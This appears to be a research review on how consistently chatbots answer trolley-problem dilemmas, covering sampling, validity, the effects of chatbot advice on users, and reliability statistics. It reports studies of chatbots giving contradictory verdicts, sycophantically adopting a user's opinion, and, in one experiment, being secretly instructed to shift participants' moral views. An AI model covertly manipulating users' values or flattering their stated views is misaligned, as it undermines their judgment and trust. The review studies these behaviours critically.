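# Test-retest reliability of chatbot verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas

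## Sacrificial dilemmas, chatbot answers and what reliability means

A chatbot can answer both "yes" and "no" to the same question about whether to let one person die so that five others live. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent GPT-4o (released by OpenAI in May 2024) one such question 1,000 times in identical wording. They named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or a no along with the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time. In 26.1% of the replies it discussed the difficulty of the choice without settling it, and in 1.7% it refused to answer.

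At those rates, two people who each sent the question once had about one chance in four of receiving opposite verdicts. (A verdict is the answer for or against the sacrifice, not the reasons given for it.) Someone who wants advice sees only one reply, and nothing in it shows that the next might have gone the other way. People may well trust the reply they get. Scientific American reported on a preprint in which 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's moral advice highly. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) describes an experiment in which contradictory advice from the 2022 version of ChatGPT swayed its readers.

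In many studies, researchers treat a model's answers to sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person's death would let several others live, as signs of its moral leanings. Researchers who asked GPT-4o only once would have classified it as for or against the sacrifice by chance.

Newer models give the same verdict far more often when asked again. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five of these models three times each, with reasoning modes on and off. No configuration varied its verdict on more than seven of the 100. This consistency eases the adviser's problem, but it doesn't establish whether a steady answer expresses a moral leaning at all.

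### The switch and footbridge dilemmas

Two cases dominate this research, and both come from philosophy papers that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson published in the 1960s and 1970s. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

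Pulling the lever and pushing the stranger both kill one person to save five, but *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes two differences between the acts. The death on the side track is a foreseeable side effect of saving the five, whereas the stranger's body is the means of saving them. Pushing also requires personal force against the victim, while pulling a lever does not.

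Utilitarians judge an act by the total good and harm it causes, so they favor the sacrifice in both cases. Deontologists hold that duties and rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even for a better result. Kant's ban on using people merely as a means counts against the push. It is a much weaker objection to pulling the lever, so Krügel and colleagues call the switch dilemma the more ambiguous of the two.

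Psychologists still often code answers to both cases the same way. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for instance, classifies "yes, morally acceptable" as a utilitarian judgment and "no" as a deontological one in either dilemma. This coding is convenient but rather crude, because a deontologist can pull the lever without contradiction, and a person who would push the stranger need not be a utilitarian. On the second point, the philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *On the Wrong Track* (2012) that virtually everyone who endorses the push makes deontological judgments in some other context, so it is implausible that they hold a utilitarian theory even implicitly.

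The usual summary of the research is that most people accept the switch and reject the push. The largest survey firmly supports only the first part. Awad and colleagues collected decisions from 70,000 visitors to a website, and in all 42 countries more of them endorsed the sacrifice in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma. But the country averages were 81% for the switch and 51% for the push, which is not a majority against pushing. The visitors were also self-selected. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32, and earlier research had found younger people more willing to accept the push. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the ordering of the two cases than for the claim that most people reject the push. A chatbot that recommends the switch but advises against the push is not contradicting itself, since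 the two dilemmas are different questions and people commonly answer them this way.

### How a chatbot arrives at "yes" or "no"

The language model behind a chatbot writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, as a University of New Mexico tutorial explains. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

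A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the leading candidates. It divides every score before the conversion, so that a token with score $z_i$ has probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

at temperature $T$. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates, and that at temperature 1 "Yes" has a probability of 60%. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give "Yes" 69%, and at 0.2 they give it 88%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the top-scoring token, and "Yes" comes out every time.

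The model's scores are the same from the first of those figures to the last. At temperature 0, a researcher will record perfect agreement even from a model that was close to evenly split. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that the most reliable settings may be the least representative of ordinary use. This matters for Madur's figures because three of the five models ran at temperature 0.

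Even that setting does not guarantee identical output. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), also by Lin, lists two remaining sources of variation: small numerical differences in how the hardware computes, and unannounced model updates. The setting is also unavailable on some newer models. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

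Models with a reasoning mode generate reasoning before the answer, and each token of that reasoning is also sampled. Two runs can therefore diverge early and reach opposite verdicts, even if each verdict looks nearly certain given the reasoning before it.

The model computes its scores from the text of the current conversation, and a new conversation contains no record of its earlier answers. (Some chat products do carry notes from one conversation to the next, which is one reason researchers prefer to send requests through a programming interface.) For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, for example, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas, each as a separate request with no history. Without a record of its earlier verdict, a chatbot cannot stick to it out of memory or pride, as a person might. Each answer is one draw from a distribution, so researchers need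 to estimate how often a particular model, at particular settings, answers "yes" to the exact same text.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. The most relevant kind here is test-retest reliability, which Lin defines as the stability of scores when the same respondent takes the same test on separate occasions. Validity concerns whether the evidence supports interpreting a score as a sign of what the researcher set out to measure. Lin describes one strict account on which a measure is valid only if the attribute being measured exists in the respondent and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score.

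A model might answer "yes" to every question about the trolley problem because its training made that word more probable than "no". Its test-retest reliability would be perfect, but its answers would not be a valid measure of whether it favors pulling the lever, because it would also say "yes" if asked whether to leave the lever alone.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study by Pfeffer and colleagues with more models and more wordings. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" in all 100 requests. Another prompt asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and explained what each answer would mean, so that "yes" now meant opposing the sacrifice. GPT-4o-mini still answered "yes" 91 times in 100. The reasoning model o3-mini went from 100 "yes" answers to 0, as a model that consistently favors pulling the lever should.

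A bias toward the word "yes" cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini answered "no" to "Should I push the person off the bridge?" 93 times in 100 on the footbridge dilemma. The model may have mishandled the negation, or its training may have tied the name of the trolley problem to "yes". Under either explanation, the reversed question showed that a hundred identical answers, which looked like a firm utilitarian verdict, were not evidence of one.

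Newer models can still have this problem. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, was strongly biased toward answering "no", regardless of which verdict "no" expressed. In Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting, all such biases were small.

Reliability limits validity, because a score that varies at random cannot track anything closely. But raising reliability need not raise validity. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) demonstrate this directly in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, though only for one small model and one training method. They trained Google's Gemma-4 4B by rewarding the moral arguments that the model itself judged best. Before training, reversing the order of the answer options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios; afterwards, it did so on only 6.6%. Yet when given each side's account of the same conflict, the model still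 sided with both narrators almost as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

### Three changes that get called inconsistency

Reports that a chatbot contradicts itself can describe quite different events. The user may have resampled, which means sending the identical prompt again in a new conversation. They may have paraphrased the question, changing its wording but not the moral facts. Or they may have kept the dilemma's wording but placed it after other messages.

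Changing verdicts under resampling is a fault in an adviser. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, compare it to saying that a promise ought to be kept and later, having learned nothing new, that the same promise ought to be broken. The two judgments are incompatible, so at least one is wrong.

A chatbot's verdicts can be inconsistent because of how the question is asked. When a prompt permits only "yes" or "no", a model that scores both answers equally has to choose at random, and it would serve the user better by reporting that the scores are equal. People are also inconsistent. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people rate six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, an average of 14% switched sides of the scale on each dilemma. That rate is a fair benchmark for a chatbot, but an adviser should aim to be more consistent.

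It is also a fault if a verdict changes when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", though labels are morally irrelevant under any moral theory. Other rewordings only look like paraphrases. When Himmelreich replaced "Should I push the person?" with a question about whether pushing is morally permissible, GPT-4o-mini's "yes" answers rose from 7% to 92%. Himmelreich treats both wordings as attempts to elicit the same disposition. But an act can be permissible without being what one should do, so someone who held that view of the push could consistently answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

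Resampling and paraphrase also need separate measurements, because a model can be steady under one and not the other. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes them by giving models some of the same scenarios again after three to four weeks. A model that fails this retest is unstable even on identical prompts, while one that passes but changes its choices when the story is told differently is sensitive to framing. Without the retest, the two are easy to confuse. If a researcher asks GPT-4o two differently worded questions, once each, and gets opposite verdicts, the wording may not be the cause, because GPT-4o's verdict often changed with no rewording. A paraphrase has an effect only if verdicts change more often than they do under resampling alone, which is the noise floor.

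A chatbot may be right to change its verdict only when the conversation is different. The earlier messages might contain a good argument or a fact that bears on the choice, such as that the person on the side track has time to step clear, or that the lever is broken. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that philosophers welcome changes of mind that respond to reasons. An adviser who ignored such information would be a bad adviser.

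The same messages might instead contain small talk, or a user's unsupported statement that pulling the lever is wrong. Small talk is no reason to change a verdict, and a user's opinion is at most a weak one. If a model adopts whichever opinion the user states, it is not using that opinion as evidence. Researchers call this pattern sycophancy and can test for it by running the same conversation twice, with the user taking opposite sides.

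Agreement within a single conversation may not show that a chatbot's verdict is reliable, because the model computes each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. Lin notes that this creates pressure toward coherence with whatever came first. If the first "yes" was due to chance, a second "yes" two messages later may only be following it. A retest therefore has to start from an empty conversation.

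## Contradictory trolley advice and its effect on users

On December 14, 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues asked it for moral advice, starting a new conversation before each prompt. One of their prompts read "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" Another asked what the right thing to do is when choosing between letting five people die and sacrificing someone else. Some replies argued for the sacrifice and some against it. A week later, the researchers showed three of each to people.

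### The experiment on readers

A total of 1,851 US residents took a five-minute online survey on December 21. Each read either the switch or the footbridge dilemma, together with a screenshot of one of the six replies, and then judged whether the sacrifice was right. About half were told that the reply came from ChatGPT, described as a chatbot that "uses deep learning to talk like a human". The others saw the same words credited to a moral advisor, with every reference to ChatGPT removed. Participants were randomly assigned to one of 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two named sources and three versions of each argument.

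At the end, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and which side the advice supported. Only 767 people (41%) got both right. The researchers analyzed only this group, as they had registered in advance.

In a follow-up study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that the advice influenced participants in both dilemmas. On the footbridge dilemma, 63% approved of pushing a man to his death after reading ChatGPT's advice for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading its advice against. When the same texts came from the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. With either source, a majority approved only after reading the advice for the sacrifice. The effect was also clear on the switch dilemma (p < 0.001 with either source).

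Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice worked almost equally well whether or not people knew that a chatbot had written it. This slightly overstates the result for the footbridge dilemma. Judgments differed by 38 percentage points between people advised for and against the sacrifice when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, and by 55 points when it was attributed to a moral advisor. The difference between these gaps narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Naming the chatbot may have somewhat weakened the effect of its advice, but did not eliminate it.

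In the survey, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Krügel and colleagues infer that people underestimate how much the advice influenced them, but this does not follow from the 80% alone. In the footbridge dilemma with ChatGPT's advice, for example, 25% of one group and 63% of the other approved of the push. If 44% (the midpoint) would have approved without advice, the advice needed to change the minds of only 19 people in 100 in each group, and the other 81 could truthfully say they would have judged the same.

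The judgments that participants said they would have made on their own are better evidence of whether they knew the advice had swayed them. These hypothetical judgments still leaned toward the advice in every comparison, which would not have happened if participants had known whether it had swayed them. The lean was significantly smaller than in the actual judgments in only one of the four comparisons (the moral advisor on the footbridge dilemma). Participants thought other people were more easily swayed than they were, and only 67% thought that others would have judged the same without advice.

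### Weaknesses in the design

The first stage showed that ChatGPT could argue for either side, but revealed little about how often it did so. The article doesn't report how many prompts the researchers sent or how many replies fell on each side. The researchers chose to keep three replies for each side, so the even split doesn't show how often a user would have received each verdict.

The first stage also did not separate the effect of rewording the question from the effect of asking it again. An earlier version of the article, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), also reports that the first reply argued for the sacrifice, and that the verdict then varied "randomly" as the researchers rephrased the question and kept asking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), the language-technology researcher Pablo Haya Coll attributed the contradictions to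 ChatGPT's sensitivity to small changes in wording. He may be right, but the researchers had not measured how much the verdict varied when the wording stayed the same, so his explanation cannot be checked against their results.

The exclusions are a more serious problem for the second stage. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the outset, but excluding people after they have seen the advice can undo this. People who skimmed the screenshot would have been unlikely to follow the advice or remember it, so they tended to be excluded. Someone who approved of the push against ChatGPT's advice might have misremembered that advice as favorable and been excluded too. Both kinds of exclusion make the advice look more influential than it was. If it had no effect on the 59% who failed the checks, the 38-point gap would shrink to about 16 points across everyone recruited. That assumption is pessimistic,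 and the researchers registered the exclusion rule in advance, so they didn't pick it to suit the results. Still, the reported gap describes people who paid attention to the advice and remembered it, and it probably overstates the effect on the rest.

The study also had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice. The gap between 63% and 25% is still good evidence that the advice had an effect, since the groups differed only in the advice they read. But without that group, we can't tell whether the advice for the sacrifice raised approval, the advice against it lowered approval, or both. The survey by Awad and colleagues can't replace the missing group because its international sample was self-selected.

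Each participant read a screenshot of a single reply and made a judgment immediately, so it is unknown how long the influence lasted. No participant saw ChatGPT contradict itself, because the contradictory replies went to different people.

### Two studies in Japan

Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) compares judgments made with and without advice. In January 2024, 111 Japanese adults judged both trolley dilemmas without advice; 50.5% thought it right to pull the lever, and 22.5% thought it right to push. In February, 1,814 other people each answered one of four questions, two of which were the trolley dilemmas, after reading advice that Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert.

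To produce this advice, Ikeda had GPT-4 write several comments in favor of each option, asked eight students to rate how persuasive they were, and chose texts with similar ratings for the two sides. This guards against one side having the better text. Despite its title, the study contains no evidence on whether ChatGPT's own advice was inconsistent, because Ikeda requested arguments for each side.

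On the switch dilemma, people's judgments moved toward whichever advice they had read (p < 0.001). On the footbridge dilemma, Ikeda detected no difference between the four advised groups and the unadvised one (p = 0.306). A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, because the test asks only whether the five groups differ in any way and is less sensitive than a direct comparison of advice for and advice against. But each group had more than 100 people, and a gap of 38 or 55 points would hardly have escaped it. The advice must have done much less to these readers than to the Americans. (The unadvised group is a weaker benchmark than it looks, since its members took a separate survey some weeks earlier, alongside several other questionnaires.)

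Ikeda offers two possible reasons: logical advice may not change judgments that rest on strong negative feelings, and Japanese readers may be especially resistant to it. Later evidence from Japan counts against both. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had 130 people, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, judge the two dilemmas. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their judgment, read the argument aloud and judged again. Participants reversed their judgment 32% of the time on the switch dilemma and 37% of the time on the footbridge dilemma.

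Some of those reversals would probably have happened anyway. The study had no control group that judged twice without a counterargument, and in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest an average of 14% of participants changed sides without hearing one. The experimenter may also have added pressure by reminding participants of their first answer before presenting the case against it. Even with a generous allowance for both effects, a chatbot's arguments probably can change Japanese judgments about the push.

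The two results can be reconciled. Everyone in the study by Tamura and colleagues was given an argument against their own view. In Ikeda's study, more than three quarters of people would probably have rejected the push without any advice, so most of those who read the advice against it already agreed and had no reason to change their answer.

### Advice without an argument

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues tested whether these replies influence people because they contain reasons. They used only the footbridge dilemma because the first experiment had found a strong effect there. They took one of the original replies for the sacrifice and one against it, and made a second version of each by deleting everything except the recommendation. The analysis covers 1,269 people who passed the same two checks as before, so it shares that weakness with the first experiment. Again, no group judged the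 dilemma without advice.

| Survey | Source named | Approved of the push after advice for | After advice against | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| December 2022, with argument | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| May 2023, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023, with argument | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| May 2023, recommendation only | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 |
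| May 2023, recommendation only | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The versions with an argument nearly repeated the first experiment. Removing the argument didn't weaken the advice's effect for either source. If anything, the gaps grew, though no difference between the versions with and without the argument was statistically significant.

Krügel and colleagues argue that people dislike having to choose between two bad outcomes, so they seize on any advice as an easy way out and find a justification afterwards. They base the claim about justification on ratings from 0 to 6. Participants granted ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor (2.28 against 2.91). Yet among those who had followed advice that came with an argument, participants who believed it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who believed the same text came from the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79).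 On their account, the ChatGPT group couldn't appeal to the authority of the source, so they credited the advice itself.

The ratings are consistent with the account but don't establish it. The survey didn't measure distress or relief, and it included no easy question, where advice should have less effect if the account is right. Plausibility was compared only among people who followed the advice, and those who followed a chatbot may differ from those who followed a moral advisor, despite random assignment. Some readers may have rated the chatbot's text generously because they expected less of it. The arguments may also have made no difference because anyone who has just read the footbridge dilemma can work out unaided that five lives are more than one and that pushing a man off a bridge is killing him.

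People don't accept just any advice, either. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. In one of their three studies, 663 people in the UK asked questions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which then recommended the selfish option. The recommendation was no more persuasive with sensible reasons than with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which agrees with the footbridge result. On a 100-point scale, people moved about seven points toward the recommendation when it came without reasons, and about seven points away from it when the reasons were absurd, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price.

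Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough" and check only for obvious errors. This fits both sets of results better than the idea that people seize any way out of an agonizing choice, since deciding whether to keep a promise about a laptop is hardly agonizing. A contradictory chatbot would easily pass such a check because each of its replies is fluent and sensible, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares two of them.

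### Influence and inconsistency are separate problems

Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' moral judgment, and that the harm comes from the inconsistency of its advice. The experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot's advice changes what people judge to be right, though the size of the effect varies a great deal with the setting. But they don't test whether the inconsistency causes the harm, because they include no consistent chatbot for comparison.

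A small calculation with the footbridge figures shows how the two come apart. Suppose that ChatGPT argues for the sacrifice in a share $q$ of its replies and against it in the rest, and that all readers respond as they did in the first experiment. The share who approve of the push is then

$$A(q) = 0.63\,q + 0.25\,(1-q)$$

After advice from a maximally inconsistent chatbot ($q = 0.5$), 44% of readers favor the push, compared with 63% if the chatbot always argues for the sacrifice and 25% if it always argues against it. In all three cases, at least 38 readers in 100 would have judged differently after the opposite reply. Consistency doesn't reduce that number, but it sends all of these readers in the same direction instead of leaving the direction to chance.

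An inconsistent chatbot gives people opposite judgments on the same question for reasons unrelated to it. This is unfair to the individual, who is in effect following a coin toss, but across many users the errors partly offset each other. A consistent chatbot does good if it is right, which is the hope Krügel and colleagues began with, but if it is wrong, its errors accumulate across users.

Experiments confirm that chatbots with a consistent moral position influence people's moral judgments. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones. In one experiment, 274 Americans judged 20 dilemmas, either alone or after discussing each one with one of the two chatbots. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act led to a better overall result. In the other half,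 the benefit was too small to justify the harm under either theory. Comparing the two halves allowed the researchers to score deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately.

People who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological scale than people who had judged alone, and 0.75 lower on the utilitarian scale. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and did not change deontological scores. These shifts are large, and neither chatbot contradicted itself. Participants judged each dilemma right after discussing it, so some of the shift may be agreement with the last thing they had read, and a changed score does not necessarily mean a changed moral outlook.

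In a field study by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*, by contrast, each participant heard both sides from the same advisor. As part of a course, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an advisor, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to the reverse (about 4 million). They chose first unaided, again after their advisor recommended minimizing total deaths, and a third time after the same advisor recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead.

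Thirty cadets changed their choice after the first recommendation, and 28 of these changed it again after the second. Sixteen of the 30 finished with their original choice. The robot and the human were about equally influential.

Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values once they hear advice that agrees with them. But the cadets may simply have followed the most recent advice, since everyone who changed at the last step moved toward it. Of the 20 cadets whose final choice differed from their first, 19 had become more protective of civilians, and a return to their own values should not have taken them past their starting point. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order and the typical cadet already leaned toward protecting the civilians. It also had no group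 that answered three times without advice, so it is unclear how much of the movement was ordinary wavering.

The contradiction seems to have made the advisor somewhat less credible, since the share of written explanations that mentioned trust in it fell from 18% to 9%, but cadets still moved with the second recommendation. The effects of contradictory advice may therefore largely cancel out for someone who hears both sides. An inconsistent chatbot would most affect the judgment of a user who gets only one answer, like the participants who read a single screenshot in 2022.

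### How long the influence lasts

In the studies of single replies and in the cadet study, people gave their judgments right after the advice. Another experiment by Lyu and colleagues followed 124 people for three weeks. The participants judged the 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and by 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

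Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. Memory could account for part of it, because the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have repeated their earlier answers. They also had about 49 exchanges each with a chatbot that always argued for the same side, which is far more exposure than a single screenshot.

Shorter conversations can also have lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of ordinary wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. On average, the low ratings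 rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings stayed the same for cases that participants had chatted about without discussing morality.

However, the persuading chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle on a second measurement even without persuasion. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because the ratings for those cases averaged close to the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness. The findings on persistence are therefore only suggestive, and they apply to chatbots that push steadily in one direction. They do not show how long a verdict's influence lasts when a user has read it once.

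### Proposed remedies

Krügel and colleagues first considered having chatbots decline to take sides. They argue that chatbots should not take sides because they are not moral agents, and that ideally a chatbot would present arguments for both sides along with a caveat. However, while developers can easily train a chatbot to recognize the trolley problem, everyday dilemmas are subtler, and the researchers point out that a user would not notice when the chatbot had missed one. In their follow-up, they note that ChatGPT had by then stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, and that a chatbot that declined every question with a moral aspect would be fairly useless.

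Presenting both sides looks more promising than refusing. It leaves out the recommendation, which seems to be what moves people, so it would address both influence and inconsistency. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection, Haya Coll suggested that users themselves ask for arguments for and against. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisors show competing values together. Their own experiment, though, presented the two sides one after the other, and the later one had more influence. A chatbot that presents both sides still has to put one second, and none of these studies measured whether the order matters within a single reply.

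Labeling the advisor as a chatbot has had little effect in any of the experiments. For this reason, Krügel and colleagues put most of their hope in teaching people about the limits of chatbots, and the follow-up adds "ethical literacy", meaning that people have firmer moral convictions of their own.

None of these studies tested such a course, and the indirect evidence on its first part is discouraging. In another experiment, Landes and colleagues had a chatbot give half of 490 participants useless advice before the main dilemma. For instance, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant as ways to handle teammates who don't do their share of the work. These participants rated the chatbot as far less trustworthy than the others did, but its sensible-looking advice about the dilemma then influenced them just as much. Knowing that the chatbot was unreliable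 apparently didn't lead them to discount its later advice. Trust in AI also didn't predict who changed their judgment in the studies by Ikeda and by Tamura and colleagues.

The case for ethical literacy is slightly better. Tamura and colleagues reported more reversals among people who had found the judgment difficult and, on the switch dilemma, among those less confident in it. In Ikeda's study, people who generally worry about having decided wrongly were easier to sway. These correlations don't show that training would make anyone harder to sway. Being harder to sway wouldn't always be an improvement, since a person can be confident and mistaken.

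Any such course would also have to compete with people's own experience of chatbots. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports a 2023 blind test in which people preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist 59.6% of the time. In a further study, participants who had resisted taking advice from a chatbot grew more willing as they saw how good it was. In class, students could send a chatbot the same question several times. With GPT-4o, they would soon have seen a contradiction. Newer models mostly repeat their verdict, so the exercise would reassure students without showing whether the advice is any good.

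## Asking the identical question again

The simplest way to test a chatbot's reliability is to ask it the same question repeatedly. Measuring reliability from the answers takes some care, because psychologists designed the usual measure for groups of people, and here there is only one respondent.

### Agreement, entropy and kappa

Suppose that a model gives answer $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its replies. Two independent runs both give that answer with probability $p_i^2$, so the chance that they agree is

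$$A = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The probability that two runs of GPT-4o produce the same kind of reply to the switch dilemma is the sum of the squared shares of its four kinds of reply, $0.415^2 + 0.307^2 + 0.261^2 + 0.017^2 \approx 0.33$, or about one in three.

The formula overstates agreement when there are few runs, because it lets each reply match itself. Three runs that split two to one give 0.56, though only one of the three pairs matches. Counting matching pairs directly is better in that case. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* did this by dividing the number of matching choices by the number of scenarios given to a model twice.

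Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. Dividing it by its maximum puts it on a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (all $k$ answers equally common):

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

GPT-4o's answers to the switch dilemma have a normalized entropy of 0.83. This score depends on how many answer categories the researcher allows. A model that splits evenly between "yes" and "no" scores 1 if those are the only categories, but 0.5 if there are four. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) combines normalized entropy with three-run retests, which show how much verdicts vary when the wording stays the same and so provide a baseline for its tests of rewording.

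Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each run drew its answers at random from the model's overall mix, regardless of the dilemma. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Kappa is useless for a single dilemma. The overall mix of answers is then the mix for that dilemma, so $p_e$ equals the expected $p_o$, and kappa is about 0 for any model whose answers vary at all. Kappa becomes informative with several dilemmas. A model that answers "yes" to each dilemma 98% of the time has an agreement of 96% and a kappa of 0, which is fair because its answers do not depend on what the dilemma says. But kappa would be just as low for a model with good reasons to say "yes" every time, if the researcher had picked only dilemmas in which the sacrifice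 was clearly right.

### Why the usual correlation does not apply

Psychologists usually report test-retest reliability as a correlation. If respondent $j$ scores $x_j$ on the first occasion and $y_j$ on the second, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)(y_j-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2\,\sum_j (y_j-\bar y)^2}}$$

Every term in the formula measures how far a respondent's score is from the average score. If one model answers one dilemma twice, there is only one pair of scores. Each score is then the average for its round, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

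Collecting more replies to the same question doesn't make a test-retest correlation a useful measure of consistency. Suppose a researcher arbitrarily pairs 1,000 replies from the same model and computes the correlation across the 500 pairs. If the model always says "yes", the scores don't vary and the correlation is undefined. If it says "yes" 95% or 50% of the time, the correlation is about zero in both cases, because the two replies in each pair are independent.

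A test-retest correlation requires differences, between models or between dilemmas, that can persist from one occasion to the next. A researcher could give one dilemma to several models twice. A high correlation would then mean that the models most in favor of the sacrifice the first time were also most in favor the second time. The researcher could instead give several dilemmas to one model twice, and a high correlation would mean that the model ranked them in much the same order both times.

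Both versions of the correlation depend on what else is in the set. Adding one plainly acceptable sacrifice and one monstrous one would raise the second correlation without making the model any steadier on the original dilemmas. A shift that affects every score equally also leaves a correlation unchanged. For these reasons, a correlation from a study of people is not directly comparable to an agreement rate from a model.

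### A thousand requests per dilemma

Pfeffer and colleagues also sent GPT-4o a footbridge prompt 1,000 times. They then sent both prompts 1,000 times each to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons before it answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares they report.

| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused | Two-run agreement | Normalized entropy |
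|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 33% | 0.83 |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 98% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 80% | 0.29 |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 31% | 0.90 |

Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that o1-mini, a reasoning model, uses some of its extra processing to produce more stable answers. The results on the switch dilemma fit this suggestion, but on the footbridge dilemma o1-mini was far less stable than GPT-4o. Reliability is a property of a model and a dilemma together, so any comparison of the two models has to name the dilemma. Over both dilemmas combined, the models have almost the same kappa (0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for o1-mini).

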